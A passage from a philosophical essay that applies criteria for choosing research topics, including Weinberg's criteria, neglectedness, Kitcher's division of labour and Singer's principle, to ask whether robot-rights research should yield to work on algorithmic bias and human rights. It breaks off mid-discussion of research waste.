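Weisskopf and Weinberg agreed about the criteria and most of the facts, but meant different things by "remote". Weisskopf was thinking of how deep a discovery goes, and Weinberg of how many other scientists need it to make progress. Each also rated his own field highly. The criteria helped them find exactly where they disagreed, but did not settle which field deserved the money.

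Weinberg meant his criteria for "Big Science", a limit that matters for robot rights. He strongly favoured supporting work that "rates zero on all the external criteria" if it was ripe, competent and fairly small in scale, and compared this to public support for artists and musicians. He would not have minded the low grades of high-energy physics if it had been cheap, and its cost concerned him less than the brilliant people it employed, who could have contributed more elsewhere.

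### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to find out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good, often rank problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 to help a charitable funder choose causes. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later adopted a version with exact definitions. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises this version, sets them out, using "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

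- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or pound

If we multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or pound. Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem does 50 units of good, that 10 per cent more money would solve another 2 per cent of it, and that people spend £1 million a year on it. Importance is 50, tractability is 0.2, and an extra pound increases the resources by 0.0001 per cent. The product is 0.001 units of good per pound. If people already spent £10 million a year and the other two figures stayed the same, the next pound would do a tenth as much good.

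*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too much weight to its third factor, neglectedness. The factor is easy to misuse by itself. It depends only on how much people spend now, so a topic nobody has spent anything on is infinitely neglected, even if it is silly. It also depends on where one draws the boundaries. Robot rights looks neglected as its own subject, but less so as part of the ethics of technology. Someone who redraws the boundary also has to recalculate the other two factors, which a person who scores each factor separately from one to ten may not do.

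Neglect matters because people usually take the easiest steps first, so later steps achieve less. Where this is false, neglect is little help in ranking problems. If every pound removed the same amount of a problem until it was gone, the next pound would do as much good on a crowded problem as on a neglected one of the same kind.

The definitions also fix how quickly returns diminish if tractability stays constant as spending rises. Each 1 per cent increase in resources then does the same amount of good, whether it takes spending from £100 to £101 or from £1 million to £1.01 million. When a topic receives R units of effort, the next unit does S/R units of good, where S combines importance and tractability. Adding up these gains gives a total value that grows as S·ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm.

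### When the right share is zero

Suppose two topics follow this rule, with S = 10 for the lesser and S = 100 for the greater. At present, 1,000 units of effort go to the greater topic and 20 to the lesser. The next unit would do about 100/1,000 = 0.1 units of good on the greater topic and 10/20 = 0.5 on the lesser. So the lesser topic, though only a tenth as important, should have more effort than it gets.

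Peirce's rule gives the best division. If the lesser topic receives R₁ units and the greater R₂, their marginal values must be equal:

10/R₁ = 100/R₂

So R₂ is ten times R₁, and since they add up to 1,020, the lesser topic should get about 93 units and the greater about 927. A topic that is a tenth as important still gets a tenth as much effort. If the lesser topic were already receiving 200 units, the critic would be right that it had too many, but that would justify only a cut to about 93.

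This example cannot test whether anyone should abandon a topic altogether, because the formula rules that out. As R approaches zero, S/R grows without limit, so even a trivial topic has an enormously valuable first hour. Few topics are like that. A more cautious formula, S·ln(1 + R/10), gives a marginal value of S/(10 + R), so the first unit is worth about S/10, which may be large but is finite.

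Let S be 10 for the lesser topic and 200 for the greater, with 100 units to divide. The first unit on the lesser topic would be worth 10/10 = 1. Even if the greater topic gets all 100 units, its last one is worth 200/110, or about 1.8, so the lesser topic should get nothing. It should get its first unit only when the greater topic's marginal value has fallen to 1, at R = 190, where 200/(10 + R) = 1. With 400 units, the best division is 10 for the lesser topic and 390 for the greater.

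Scarcity can therefore justify giving a topic no research effort, and critics of robot-rights research are not making an elementary mistake when they propose this. But three conditions must hold. The first unit of effort on the lesser topic must have limited value. The total effort available must be small enough that even the last unit is worth more on the greater topic than on the lesser one. And people must be able to move effort from one topic to the other. The second condition is easier to meet for one researcher with a free year than for universities worldwide, which employ enough people to greatly reduce the returns from further work on the greater topic.

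Small errors in the estimates can also determine whether a topic's share should be exactly zero. If S for the lesser topic is 20 instead of 10, its first unit is worth 2, which is more than 1.8, so the topic should get about one of the 100 units. With these numbers, a critic must know the lesser topic's value to within a factor of two to show that its share should be zero. A much rougher estimate would be enough if the greater topic were a thousand times as important.

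Both formulas assume that the first hours are the most productive. Peirce came to doubt this for subjects people know almost nothing about, where he thought the first increments of knowledge "cost more than they come to". A historian who needs three years to learn a dead language before she can read any of her sources gains almost nothing from one year. For a topic like that, a small share of attention may be the worst choice, and it may be better to commit to the whole effort or none of it.

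### Promise in the philosophy of science

Larry Laudan, who introduced the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, proposed a simpler test. As Fischer explains, Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most, and most significant, problems. But he thought it is always rational to pursue a research tradition that solves problems faster than its rivals. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved ten and solves five more each year. A doctor treating a patient today should rely on the old theory, but a student looking for a thesis topic has good reason to work on the new one.

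Laudan's test is less useful for comparing research on robot rights with research on human rights, because the two are not rival answers to the same questions. Applying it would require first deciding how many solved problems about moral status equal one about forced labour, which was the original difficulty. The test also depends on a record of past success, which a new line of inquiry does not have. Finally, it is a test of when pursuing a line of inquiry is rational, and it does not require scientists to drop lines that are progressing more slowly.

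Other philosophers look for signs of future success. The University of Turku lists seven proposals that Jamie Shaw collected. One is to consider whether an idea is likely to unify separate areas or open up new ones, and another is to consider whether it is likely to prove true for the least time and energy. Most were written with scientific theories in mind, so they are little help in deciding whether to study theories of ulcers or theories of justice.

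Duerr and Fischer offer a more general framework modeled on health economics, where officials decide which treatments a limited budget should cover. An evaluator estimates how valuable a project's possible results are and how likely the project is to achieve them, then weighs this expected gain against the cost. A project ranks above another if it offers a larger expected gain at the same cost, or the same expected gain at a lower cost. Usually projects differ in both, and the evaluator has to judge whether the additional gain is worth the additional cost.

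Sometimes the evaluator can be confident of a gain without knowing how the research will turn out. Before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012, physicists argued that they would learn a great deal from experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider whether they found the particle or excluded it. Duerr and Fischer cite this as an example of a "no-lose theorem".

One proposal for making the idea of a gain more definite is to measure it by theoretical virtues, such as how well an idea is likely to fit the evidence, how much it would explain, and how coherent it would be. Competent scientists weigh these virtues against each other, usually without calculating a number, but they can't choose the weights arbitrarily. An evaluator who rejects a colleague's proposal by treating simplicity as decisive has to apply the same weighting to past cases on which scientists agree, and revise it if it gives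 absurd results there.

This would expose some bad arguments for a ranking, such as counting speculation against robots but not against cosmology. A funder could not use it to judge how much social good a project will do, because Duerr and Fischer's virtues are intellectual. Fischer also admits, in his work on experiments, that there are few general guidelines for comparing different kinds of gain in knowledge.

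### Robot rights and algorithmic bias compared

Algorithmic bias, the tendency of some software to treat certain groups of people worse than others, is the topic that critics most often set against robot rights. The criteria rank the two differently:

| Criterion | Which topic comes first | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce's economic urgency | Robot rights, if more work would reduce our ignorance | Whether it would, which is a guess |
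| Ripeness | Bias | Little guesswork, since researchers can measure error rates now |
| Competence | No clear difference | Knowing the people in both fields |
| Scientific merit | Unclear | A guess about which neighbouring fields will need the results |
| Technological merit | Bias | Little guesswork, since engineers can use the results |
| Social merit | Bias, unless machines might soon have moral claims | A guess about those claims |
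| Importance, tractability and neglectedness | Either | Guesses about importance and tractability |
| Laudan's rate of progress | Probably bias, if one can compare them at all | A decision about what counts as a solved problem |
| Duerr and Fischer's costs and benefits | Unclear | A judgement about which results would teach us more |

Research on bias ranks highest on the criteria that need the least guesswork. A researcher can take a working system, count how often it wrongly flags Black and white defendants, change it and count again. Research on robot rights has no comparable measurement. Weinberg complained that the behavioural sciences lacked generally accepted "points of departure", and his complaint applies fairly well to research on robot rights.

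That makes the research harder to defend as Little Science. It is cheap, and Weinberg did not require cheap research to have social or technological merit. But he did require it to be ripe, and ripeness is one of this research's weakest points. A defender could reply that some parts of the subject are ripe. Lawyers can already work out, for example, what would follow if a legislature gave a household robot a right to privacy, whether or not the robot feels anything.

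Scientific merit is harder to judge. Work on whether a machine could matter morally bears on the moral status of animals and of patients with severe brain injuries, because in those cases too people must decide how to treat a being whose experiences they cannot observe directly. Fischer notes that an experimental facility can be especially worth having if it addresses several questions at once, and the same may be true of a line of inquiry. But work on bias is also connected to other fields, including statistics and anti-discrimination law, and it has produced mathematical results about which definitions of fairness can be satisfied at the same time.

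The guesses matter most for importance. Suppose research on bias is worth 100 units, and research on robot rights is worth 10,000 if future machines will have moral claims (there might be a great many of them) and nothing if they won't. If the chance of such claims is 10 per cent, the expected value of the robot research is 1,000, ten times that of the bias research. At 1 per cent the two are equal, and at 0.1 per cent the robot research is worth a tenth as much. These numbers are invented, but reasonable people differ this much about the probability, and nobody has evidence that would make them agree. The estimate of 10,000 units is no better supported than the probability.

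Neglectedness does not settle the ranking either. Robot rights is probably the more neglected topic, since Karthikeyan and Boudourides found far more grants and policy documents on reducing bias. But people may neglect a topic because further research on it would achieve little, and whether that is true of robot rights is also a guess.

Critics therefore have fairly good grounds for saying that the next hour of a suitably skilled person's time would probably do more good on bias than on robot rights, at least for people alive now. They have much less basis for saying how much more. Premise 3 depends only on which topic the time would do more good on, but in the second worked example the case for giving a topic no attention depended on the size of the difference.

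### Urgency and importance

Critics often call their preferred topic urgent, as when Birhane and colleagues write of a "far more urgent conversation". One objection is that such rankings confuse urgency with importance. In the ordinary sense, a task is important if much depends on it, and urgent if much depends on doing it soon. Peirce's "economic urgency" doesn't help to draw this distinction, because it has nothing to do with deadlines.

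Suppose a researcher can finish one study this year and another next year. A study of robots' moral status would be worth 10 units in either year. A study of a particular hiring tool would be worth 8 this year but only 2 next year, because by then many employers will have bought the tool. The total is 18 if she does the hiring study first and 12 if she does the robot study first, so she should start with the hiring study even though it is less valuable. Urgency here is a reason to postpone the robot study by a year, but not to give it up.

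If a new hiring tool came on the market every January, a researcher who always did the urgent study first might never get to her study of robots. But by spending one year on robots, she would give up a hiring study worth 8 for a robot study worth 10, so she should still do it at some point. She should keep postponing it only if each urgent study were worth more than 10.

A critic can accept all this and also compare when each benefit would arrive. The ranking then depends on when people will need the answer about robots and how long it will take to find. Calo put human-like AI at least a century away, which would make a ten-year delay nearly harmless. Long and colleagues see a realistic possibility that some systems will matter morally in the near future. Even though no machine has suffered yet, if the question takes twenty years to work out and people will need the answer in fifteen, the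 research needed to begin five years ago.

Some urgent problems also do not urgently need research. If a city already knows that its software wrongly labels Black defendants as dangerous, it can stop using the software without further research. In the second part of his essay, published in 1964, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of achieving the same end. His example was population policy in India, where officials could spend $200 million a year on studying fertility or on distributing existing contraceptives. He thought such research should not have to compete with the study of the genetic code.

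On this view, research on bias should compete with lawsuits, inspections and better regulation, and only basic research should compete with other basic research. *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a reader's notes on the two essays, objects that one study can aim at both practical use and deep understanding, and suggests that a science budget should pay for part of such work. That seems right for research on bias. Still, a critic who wants less bias may do better to ask for a change in the law than in what philosophers write about.

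### Whether anyone can estimate the value of basic questions

Peirce's rule and the cost-benefit accounts need an estimate of what research will yield, which may be impossible for basic questions. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued this, and the University of Turku follows Shaw's account of his argument. We judge a proposal by our current beliefs, but successful research can change those beliefs. Galileo's programme conflicted with much of what educated people of his time took for granted, so by their standards it did not seem worth pursuing. Feyerabend concluded that we can tell only afterwards which research was worth pursuing.

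Weinberg admitted that he had no full answer to the problem of unforeseen uses. When physicists first detected nuclear magnetic resonance, the response of atomic nuclei to radio waves in a magnetic field, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. But he thought that such surprises were exceptions, at least in technology, and that people overrated waiting for one field to solve another's problems. He also pointed out that budget officials would still choose between fields if nobody else did.

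If the objection is sound, it weakens premise 3 at least as much as it supports research on robot rights. A critic who cannot estimate the value of basic research cannot claim that it is lower than the value of something else. But a philosopher of robots cannot appeal to hidden benefits, because every other basic question might have them too, including many that nobody has time to study.

The objection is also too strong, because a gambler who cannot predict the next card can still know which game has better odds. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who revived interest in Peirce's Note, tried to estimate such odds for science as a whole. According to Mapping Ignorance, he proposed that when a field has produced Q findings of at least routine quality, about √Q of them are important. A field with 10,000 findings would have about 100 important ones, and would need another 30,000 findings to reach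 200. This is a rough generalisation at best, but if something like it is true, a funder has some reason to favour young fields without knowing what anyone will discover in them.

University of Turku suggests a different reply. People who judge research already make assumptions about how science develops, so they can state them and consider several possible futures instead of predicting one. For robot rights there might be three:

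1. No machine ever has experiences or moral claims. Research on the question is then useful mainly if it stops people from spending care and money on machines that don't need them.
2. Some machines have moral claims in fifty years. Research is then useful preparation, but most of it could wait.
3. Some machines have such claims within a few years. Research is then both important and late.

Work on bias is valuable in all three futures, because courts and employers already use the software. It would probably rank first in the first two but might not in the third. A funder who considers the third future very unlikely can therefore put bias first without predicting any discoveries. The decision is much harder for a funder who gives the third future a one in five chance.

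## Why a low-ranked topic may still deserve some effort

A funder who ranks algorithmic bias above robot rights must still decide whether to fund robot rights. Diminishing returns can justify giving it a small share, but not if the total effort is small or the gap in value between the two topics is very large. Some philosophers of science argue on other grounds that people should divide their effort among several options, even when they agree which is best.

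### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs, so every chemist uses them. Each chemist chooses sensibly, but the community never finds the structure, because only model-building would have worked and nobody tried it.

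Even without such bad luck, it can be a mistake for everyone to choose the better approach. Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two approaches to a question, which succeed or fail independently, and the question is answered if at least one succeeds. With n researchers working on it, the better approach has a 0.8(1 − e^(−n/2)) chance of success, and the weaker one has a 0.4(1 − e^(−n/2)) chance. Both chances rise quickly with the first few researchers and then level off, at 0.8 and 0.4.

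| Researchers on the better approach | Researchers on the weaker approach | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.795 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.840 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.845 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.843 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.832 |

If ten researchers all take the better approach, the tenth adds less than 0.004 to its chance of success. Alone on the weaker approach, she would have a chance of about 0.16, and her success would matter when the other nine failed, which happens about one time in five. Moving her therefore adds about 0.03 to the community's chance of an answer. The best division is seven on the better approach and three on the weaker one, even though everyone agrees which is better. With only four researchers, all of them should take the better approach.

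Kitcher's own model assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which simplifies the algebra. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances at which the better and weaker methods level off, N the number of researchers, and k a measure of how quickly the methods respond to extra people. Dividing the community is then best when

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

A research community should divide its researchers between two methods if the community is large, if a few people can achieve a lot with either method, or if the methods are about equally promising.

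Kitcher then asks how a community could arrive at a good division when nobody is in charge of it. One answer is that personal ambition can produce it. Suppose that each successful approach in the example earns a prize, and that everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. If all ten take the better approach, each has about an 8 per cent chance of a prize, and anyone who leaves for the weaker approach has about 16 per cent. People keep leaving until the split is seven to three. At that point, another person moving to the weaker approach would cut her chance from 11 to 9 per cent, and someone moving back would also lose slightly. Ten people who care only about prizes therefore reach the best division, which they would miss if each chose the better method.

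Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses the same idea to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and little or no credit to a rival who was a week away from making it. Strevens argues that this apparently harsh rule is especially good at distributing scientists among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

Credit does not always divide scientists well among approaches. Some approaches achieve little until enough people have joined, so a scientist who switches to one alone gains nothing. Kitcher found that a large community can therefore get stuck with everyone on one method. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once, so that a little "local autocracy" makes science more flexible. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the priority rule discourages scientists from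 repeating each other's studies, since the second person to get a result receives so little credit. The division of labour may then look efficient only because nobody has checked the findings.

Scientists may divide their work among competing theories even without prizes to encourage them. A student's commentary, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, argues that people who wanted only the truth would study both theories when the evidence barely favoured one, and might choose a neglected theory for what it could teach them. Fleisher's remarks about the bacterial theory of ulcers support this. If the objection is right, Kitcher underestimated high-minded scientists, but the community still gains from dividing its work.

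Kitcher's model also assumes that scientists have a fair idea of each method's chances. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) model scientists who have to find these out. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of the project, each point in the landscape is a research approach with its own payoff, which scientists learn by exploring. Mavericks who explore on their own make followers more productive, so a mixture of the two does best in many fields.

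These arguments do little to support research on robot rights when it competes with research on human rights. The three chemists using the worse method are insurance, because if they succeed, everyone gets what the other seven failed to find. But if research on reducing bias fails, a successful study of robots' moral status does nothing for the defendants whom the software mislabels. Kitcher treats the distribution of scientists across fields as a separate problem and leaves it open, along with the question of how much of its resources a society should spend on knowledge at all.

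The model does support variety within the study of robots. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris 2022) traces work on the moral and legal claims of AI to environmental ethics, animal ethics, law and research on how people interact with machines, among other sources. But these researchers often seemed unaware of each other. In 2007 one philosopher called the ethics of robot servitude "strangely neglected", and missed most of what lawyers had already written about it. Kitcher's ambitious chemists move to the less crowded approach because they can see where everyone else is working, and many of these researchers apparently could not see that.

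### If the ranking is wrong

A ranking of topics may be mistaken, and Feyerabend used the case of Galileo to warn against discarding ideas early. Kitcher gives the more recent example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and their successors came to accept that continents move. Kitcher is also glad that Joseph Priestley and a handful of other chemists persisted with phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, although they were wrong. Nobody could have told in advance, just from the existence of a stubborn minority, which group would turn out to be right.

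In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, Shaw (2018) writes that most schemes for distributing research money assume that people can predict the content of future science with reasonable accuracy. He calls this assumption the projection postulate. Research on radiation from a perfectly black body counted as research on quantum mechanics in 1910, and today it also counts as research on the greenhouse effect, which nobody in 1910 understood in its present form. A funder in 1910 who cared only about the climate would have had no reason to pay for this research.

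Shaw thinks that Kitcher's and Strevens's models of divided labour also rely on this assumption. The example of the ten researchers does, since it assumes the figures of 0.8 and 0.4. Kitcher's partial answer was that scientists often have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded, and that the numbers in his model idealise that sense. This is plausible when scientists are comparing two methods of finding a molecule's structure, but less so when they are judging the value of knowing whether a machine could have a moral claim.

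Shaw later used Feyerabend's argument about Galileo to challenge every general criterion of pursuit-worthiness. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, also describes a logical obstacle to predicting new ideas. Anyone who could fully describe a major new concept of the next century would already have invented it.

But Shaw accepts that criteria sometimes work. Reviewers seem able to recognise short-term promise, according to studies that compare their scores for papers and grant applications with how the work later turned out. Shaw thinks this ability is useful mainly for urgent science, where people need results soon. Critics of robot-rights research therefore have a stronger case when they say that work on bias will help people within a few years than when they say that work on robots never will.

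Virmajoki considers several possible futures rather than predicting one, and asks which of them each criterion would prepare people for. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, for example, want scientists to keep developing alternatives in case an accepted theory collapses. That is a good policy if scientific crises occur, but developing the alternatives will have wasted resources if none do.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a proposed particle accelerator, the Future Circular Collider, would cost too much for its chance of making discoveries, but the philosopher Michela Massimi argues that physicists also make progress by excluding possibilities. If science advances through revolutions, as Thomas Kuhn thought, even an experiment that finds nothing new might help to start one. If the mathematical structure of successful theories instead survives when they are replaced, as structural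 realists hold, it is less clear what such an experiment would achieve. A rule of funding only likely discoveries makes more sense if the structural realists are right than if Kuhn is.

Funding only research on harms that courts can already measure would likewise suit some futures better than others. But Virmajoki deliberately leaves aside how likely each future is. A funder eventually has to consider this, because people can imagine far more disasters, including robots with moral claims, than they could ever prepare for.

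The possibility of error applies to every topic, so it is no reason to favour robot rights in particular. Speculative subjects may not produce more surprises than practical ones, either. Virmajoki discusses work by Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy, who argue that taking up problems from outside science can make unexpected results more likely, partly because researchers then study a wider range of things under less controlled conditions. A study of how people train machines for low pay might produce as many surprises as one about androids.

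Uncertainty strengthens the case for funding a topic only if a little work on it would show whether more is worthwhile. Suppose a foundation has 100 grants to give. Each grant for human rights does 5 units of good. Each grant for an untested topic probably does 1 unit, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it does 20, for an average of 2.9. If the foundation had only those averages to go on, it should give every grant to human rights. But if one trial grant would show which figure is right for the untested topic, the foundation should expect to lose about 2 units on the trial, in return for a 10 per cent chance of gaining 15 units on every one of the other 99 grants by moving them to that topic. That chance is worth nearly 150 units.

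If the trial showed nothing, the 2 units would be wasted. Whether a small study of robot rights is worthwhile therefore depends largely on what it could establish. It might show whether researchers' proposed signs of consciousness agree when applied to the same AI system, but it is unlikely to settle whether any machine will ever feel pain.

### Answers needed in advance

Timing is a better defence of research on robot rights than uncertainty, because every topic is uncertain but topics differ in when people will need the results. If people will need an answer in T years and the research takes L years, it has to start within T − L years.

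Suppose that working out how to treat human-like AI would take 20 years. In 2018 Calo thought such AI was at least a century away, which in 2026 leaves at least 92 years, so researchers could wait at least another 72 before starting. If such AI arrives in 2050 instead, they must start within four years, and if it arrives in 2040, they should have started six years ago. Calo's case for leaving the subject alone for now is sound if he was right about the timing, but it fails if such AI arrives in 2040 or 2050.

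People have long guessed at such dates, as Harris's history shows. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem much faster than anyone then expected, a warning that is now more than sixty years old. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners with the Hawaii judiciary, saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 people would seriously discuss whether computers had experiences, but that machine rights would not yet be a mainstream subject. He was arguably too cautious about rights, since the European Parliament voted on electronic persons in 2017.

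Long and colleagues thought answers would be needed much sooner than Calo did, as did Suleyman. Neither was forecasting a machine that approximates all of human cognition, which Calo had in mind.

The difference matters because general ability is not the same as consciousness. A machine might do everything a lawyer or a physicist can do and feel nothing, while a much less capable one might feel something, as mice presumably do. We could therefore know exactly when AI will match human abilities and still not know when, or whether, a machine will have a moral claim, or when courts will have to deal with the question. If Suleyman is right about what users will come to believe, people may bring claims on behalf of machines that feel nothing.

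### Researchers who put the question off

In the 2000s, many of the people best placed to study how humans ought to treat machines decided to leave the question out of their work. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen launched machine ethics with a 2004 paper about how machines behave towards people and other machines. They mentioned only in passing that a few people were interested in how humans ought to treat machines. Two years later, Gianmarco Veruggio left the question out of his plan for "roboethics". In 2007, Matthias Scheutz and Charles Crowell briefly discussed robot rights but said the matter was not "of pressing urgency" because it might apply only to much more advanced robots.

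Others disagreed at the time. Peter Asaro argued in 2006 that robot ethics should cover how people treat robots, as well as the ethics of robots and of their designers. Harris suggests that the early exclusions may explain why later authors so often complain that scholars have ignored the subject.

Luciano Floridi moved in the opposite direction from most people in this history. Long before he called speculation about robots' rights distracting, he had argued that every "information entity" has a minimal moral claim, which would presumably include computers. In a 1999 paper he imagined a boy throwing stones at the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump, and held that the boy was failing to respect the cars. Harris suggests that Floridi may have changed his mind by the time of the later remark, may always have thought the claim too slight to matter much, or may just have thought legal personhood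 the wrong way to protect such things. A person can consistently think that the theory is worth years of work and that a parliament should spend its time on something else.

Scheutz and Crowell were right that the question was not urgent for the robots of 2007. The delay did harm only if an earlier start would have put researchers in a better position today, and the historical evidence on that is mixed.

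In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig examined how the law might treat intelligent machines, using as precedents the way it had treated dangerous products, animals, slaves and children. Other writers cited his article only seven times before 2007. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake. His article had 628 citations when Harris checked, more than half of them from 2018 to 2021.

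Solum's article was therefore available when many people wanted it, which supports starting early. But if he had written it in 2012, most of the people who cited it would have lost nothing. Still, one professor's work on one paper can't have delayed much other research, so even a small chance that people would need it sooner might have justified the effort.

Papers on a neglected topic remain in libraries, but expertise is lost when researchers move on. Lehman-Wilzig apparently never wrote on the subject again. Robert Freitas, who published an article on robot rights in a magazine for law students in 1985, made his career in nanotechnology. Harris recommends specialised journals, conferences and research institutions, partly because he wants the field to grow. He works for the Sentience Institute and thinks moral concern for sentient AI is important for preventing large-scale suffering. But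 the institutions he recommends do take years to build, and a government that suddenly needed twenty experts could not train them in a month.

### What waiting can save

Sometimes the best way to answer a question is to study something else first. Shaw quotes Kitcher, who praises the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan's "wise decision" to put aside human medical genetics and work on fruit flies. The results prepared the way for later discoveries about human disease. Someone curious about consciousness in robots might similarly do better to spend ten years studying it in animals, which have brains and behaviour to examine, and then return to machines with better methods.

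Early work can also go out of date. In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a test for whether a robot has feelings. The experimenter would teach it English, teach it not to lie, and then ask it. The first robot to say yes would count as a person. The idea was ingenious when no machine could hold a conversation. But an AI system that has learned from human writing can easily say yes, and it is hard to know whether anyone has taught it to be truthful about itself. Scriven could not have learned about this problem by thinking longer in 1960, because he had no chatbot to test, which a researcher today can do in an afternoon.

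Suppose that working out whether robots have moral status would take 20 researcher-years now but only 5 in ten years' time, when scientists will have better measures of consciousness and more machines to examine. Waiting would free 15 researcher-years for research on human rights. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that people will need the answer during those ten years, and that an early start would provide it in time. If lacking the answer would do as much harm as losing 100 researcher-years of other work, the expected loss from waiting is 10 researcher-years, which is less than the 15 saved, so it is better to wait. If the harm is equivalent to losing 300, the expected loss is 30, and it is better to start now.

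Waiting also saves effort only if somebody does the work that makes the question easier. Neuroscientists will go on studying consciousness whether or not anyone writes about robots, so people who wait can use those results without doing the work themselves. But people outside the subject are unlikely to work out how an AI company should treat a system when the company can't tell whether the system feels anything. That problem gets no easier if everyone waits, and it would arise well before anyone had a reliable test.

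## From low priority to should not be done

Suppose a critic has shown that research on robot rights takes hours from research on human rights, that those hours would do more good there, and that an early start on robots would gain nothing. That establishes the priority claim. To reach the abstention claim, the critic still needs a rule that turns a low ranking into a prohibition. At least four rules might do this:

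- The maximising rule. Always do the most valuable work you can.
- The fair-share rule. Do your share of the urgent work.
- The waste rule. Do not use resources in a way that needlessly fails to produce results.
- The prior-claim rule. Do not use up something to which other people have a stronger claim.

We can test each rule on three people. A philosopher spends a month on a paper about robot rights. A historian spends a month on medieval logic. A doctor in a pandemic runs a drug trial with too few patients to show whether the drug works. Most people would say that the doctor is probably doing something wrong and the historian isn't. So the critic needs a rule that counts the philosopher's work as wrong, like the doctor's, but not the historian's.

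### Always doing the most valuable work

If the critic's ranking is right and the philosopher could do something better with her month, the maximising rule forbids her paper, and the historian's for the same reason. Critics of robot rights often recommend research on biased software, but the rule would forbid even that to anyone who could do more good by working on malaria. It would also forbid Schwitzgebel's walks, which his critics don't object to, unless they helped him do better work.

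The rule can support not studying a less important topic at all, since the best share for it is sometimes zero, as in the earlier example with 100 units of effort. But if the best share for robot rights is zero, the same is probably true of most of the humanities.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a reason to hesitate before taking this as a refutation of the rule, as many people would. He published *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in 1972, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They ought to wade in, even though they will muddy their clothes. Singer explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is. He accepted that people in rich countries would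 then have to give away much more than almost any of them did, but he did not count this against the principle, because the way most people live may be wrong.

A critic can likewise say that if nearly all research fails the test, perhaps nearly all researchers should be doing something else.

This reply is coherent, but it applies equally to the philosopher and the historian, so it gives no reason to single out work on robots. Singer's principle also covers everything a person has, including her money. Suppose the philosopher earns £50,000 a year for teaching and writing about robots, and gives £20,000 of it to a group that documents forced labour. If she resigned to work for the group, it would gain an inexperienced investigator and lose £20,000, which might pay an experienced one in a poorer country. The maximising rule would then require her to keep her job.

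Singer also stated a weaker version, though he preferred the stronger one. On the weaker version, we must prevent bad things only if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. To use it against the philosopher, a critic would have to show that nothing morally significant would be lost if she stopped asking whether some machines can be wronged. Anyone who thinks it might be possible to wrong a machine will reject that claim.

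A critic who finds this too severe can say instead that doing the most valuable work is better but not obligatory, which only restates the claim that less valuable work has lower priority.

### A share of the urgent work

Singer considered the argument that nobody in his position owes more than £5, since the refugees would have enough if everyone in that position gave £5. He rejected it because most people would not give, and his £5 would then leave refugees hungry. In *The Demands of Beneficence* (1993), Liam Murphy defended the opposite view, that a person has to do only what she would have to do if everybody did their part, even when others do not.

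Suppose documenting forced labour takes 10,000 hours of academic help a year, and 500 academics can give it. Each one's share is 20 hours. If only 100 take part, on Murphy's view each still owes 20 hours, and 8,000 hours remain undone. If the hundred had to do the whole job, each would owe 100 hours, about 6 per cent of a 1,700-hour working year, and the philosopher would still have 1,600 hours left.

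The fair-share rule sets only how much urgent work she owes, so she is free to spend those hours on robots. If she skips her share she does wrong, but so does a historian who skips his, whatever either of them does instead. She may not even need to do her share through research, if teaching or giving money would help as much.

Murphy's view has a well-known difficulty. Two adults pass a pond in which two children are drowning. One walks away, and the other saves one child, which is her share. Almost everyone thinks she must now save the second child too. So a share can grow when other people fail to act, at least in an emergency. If the need were great enough to absorb every hour the philosopher has, the fair-share rule would require as much as the maximising rule, and the historian would have to give up medieval logic.

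The rule also gives a strange result for the doctor. Testing drugs in a pandemic is urgent work, so the hours he puts into his trial presumably count towards his share, even though the trial will not show whether the drug works.

### Avoidable waste

Someone who calls research on robots a waste of time may mean only that other work matters more, which leads back to the maximising rule. In a narrower sense, research is wasteful when it needlessly fails to achieve its purpose. In *Avoidable Waste in the Production and Reporting of Research Evidence* (2009), Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou gave the best-known estimate of this kind of waste, concluding that avoidable problems waste more than 85 per cent of investment in medical research.

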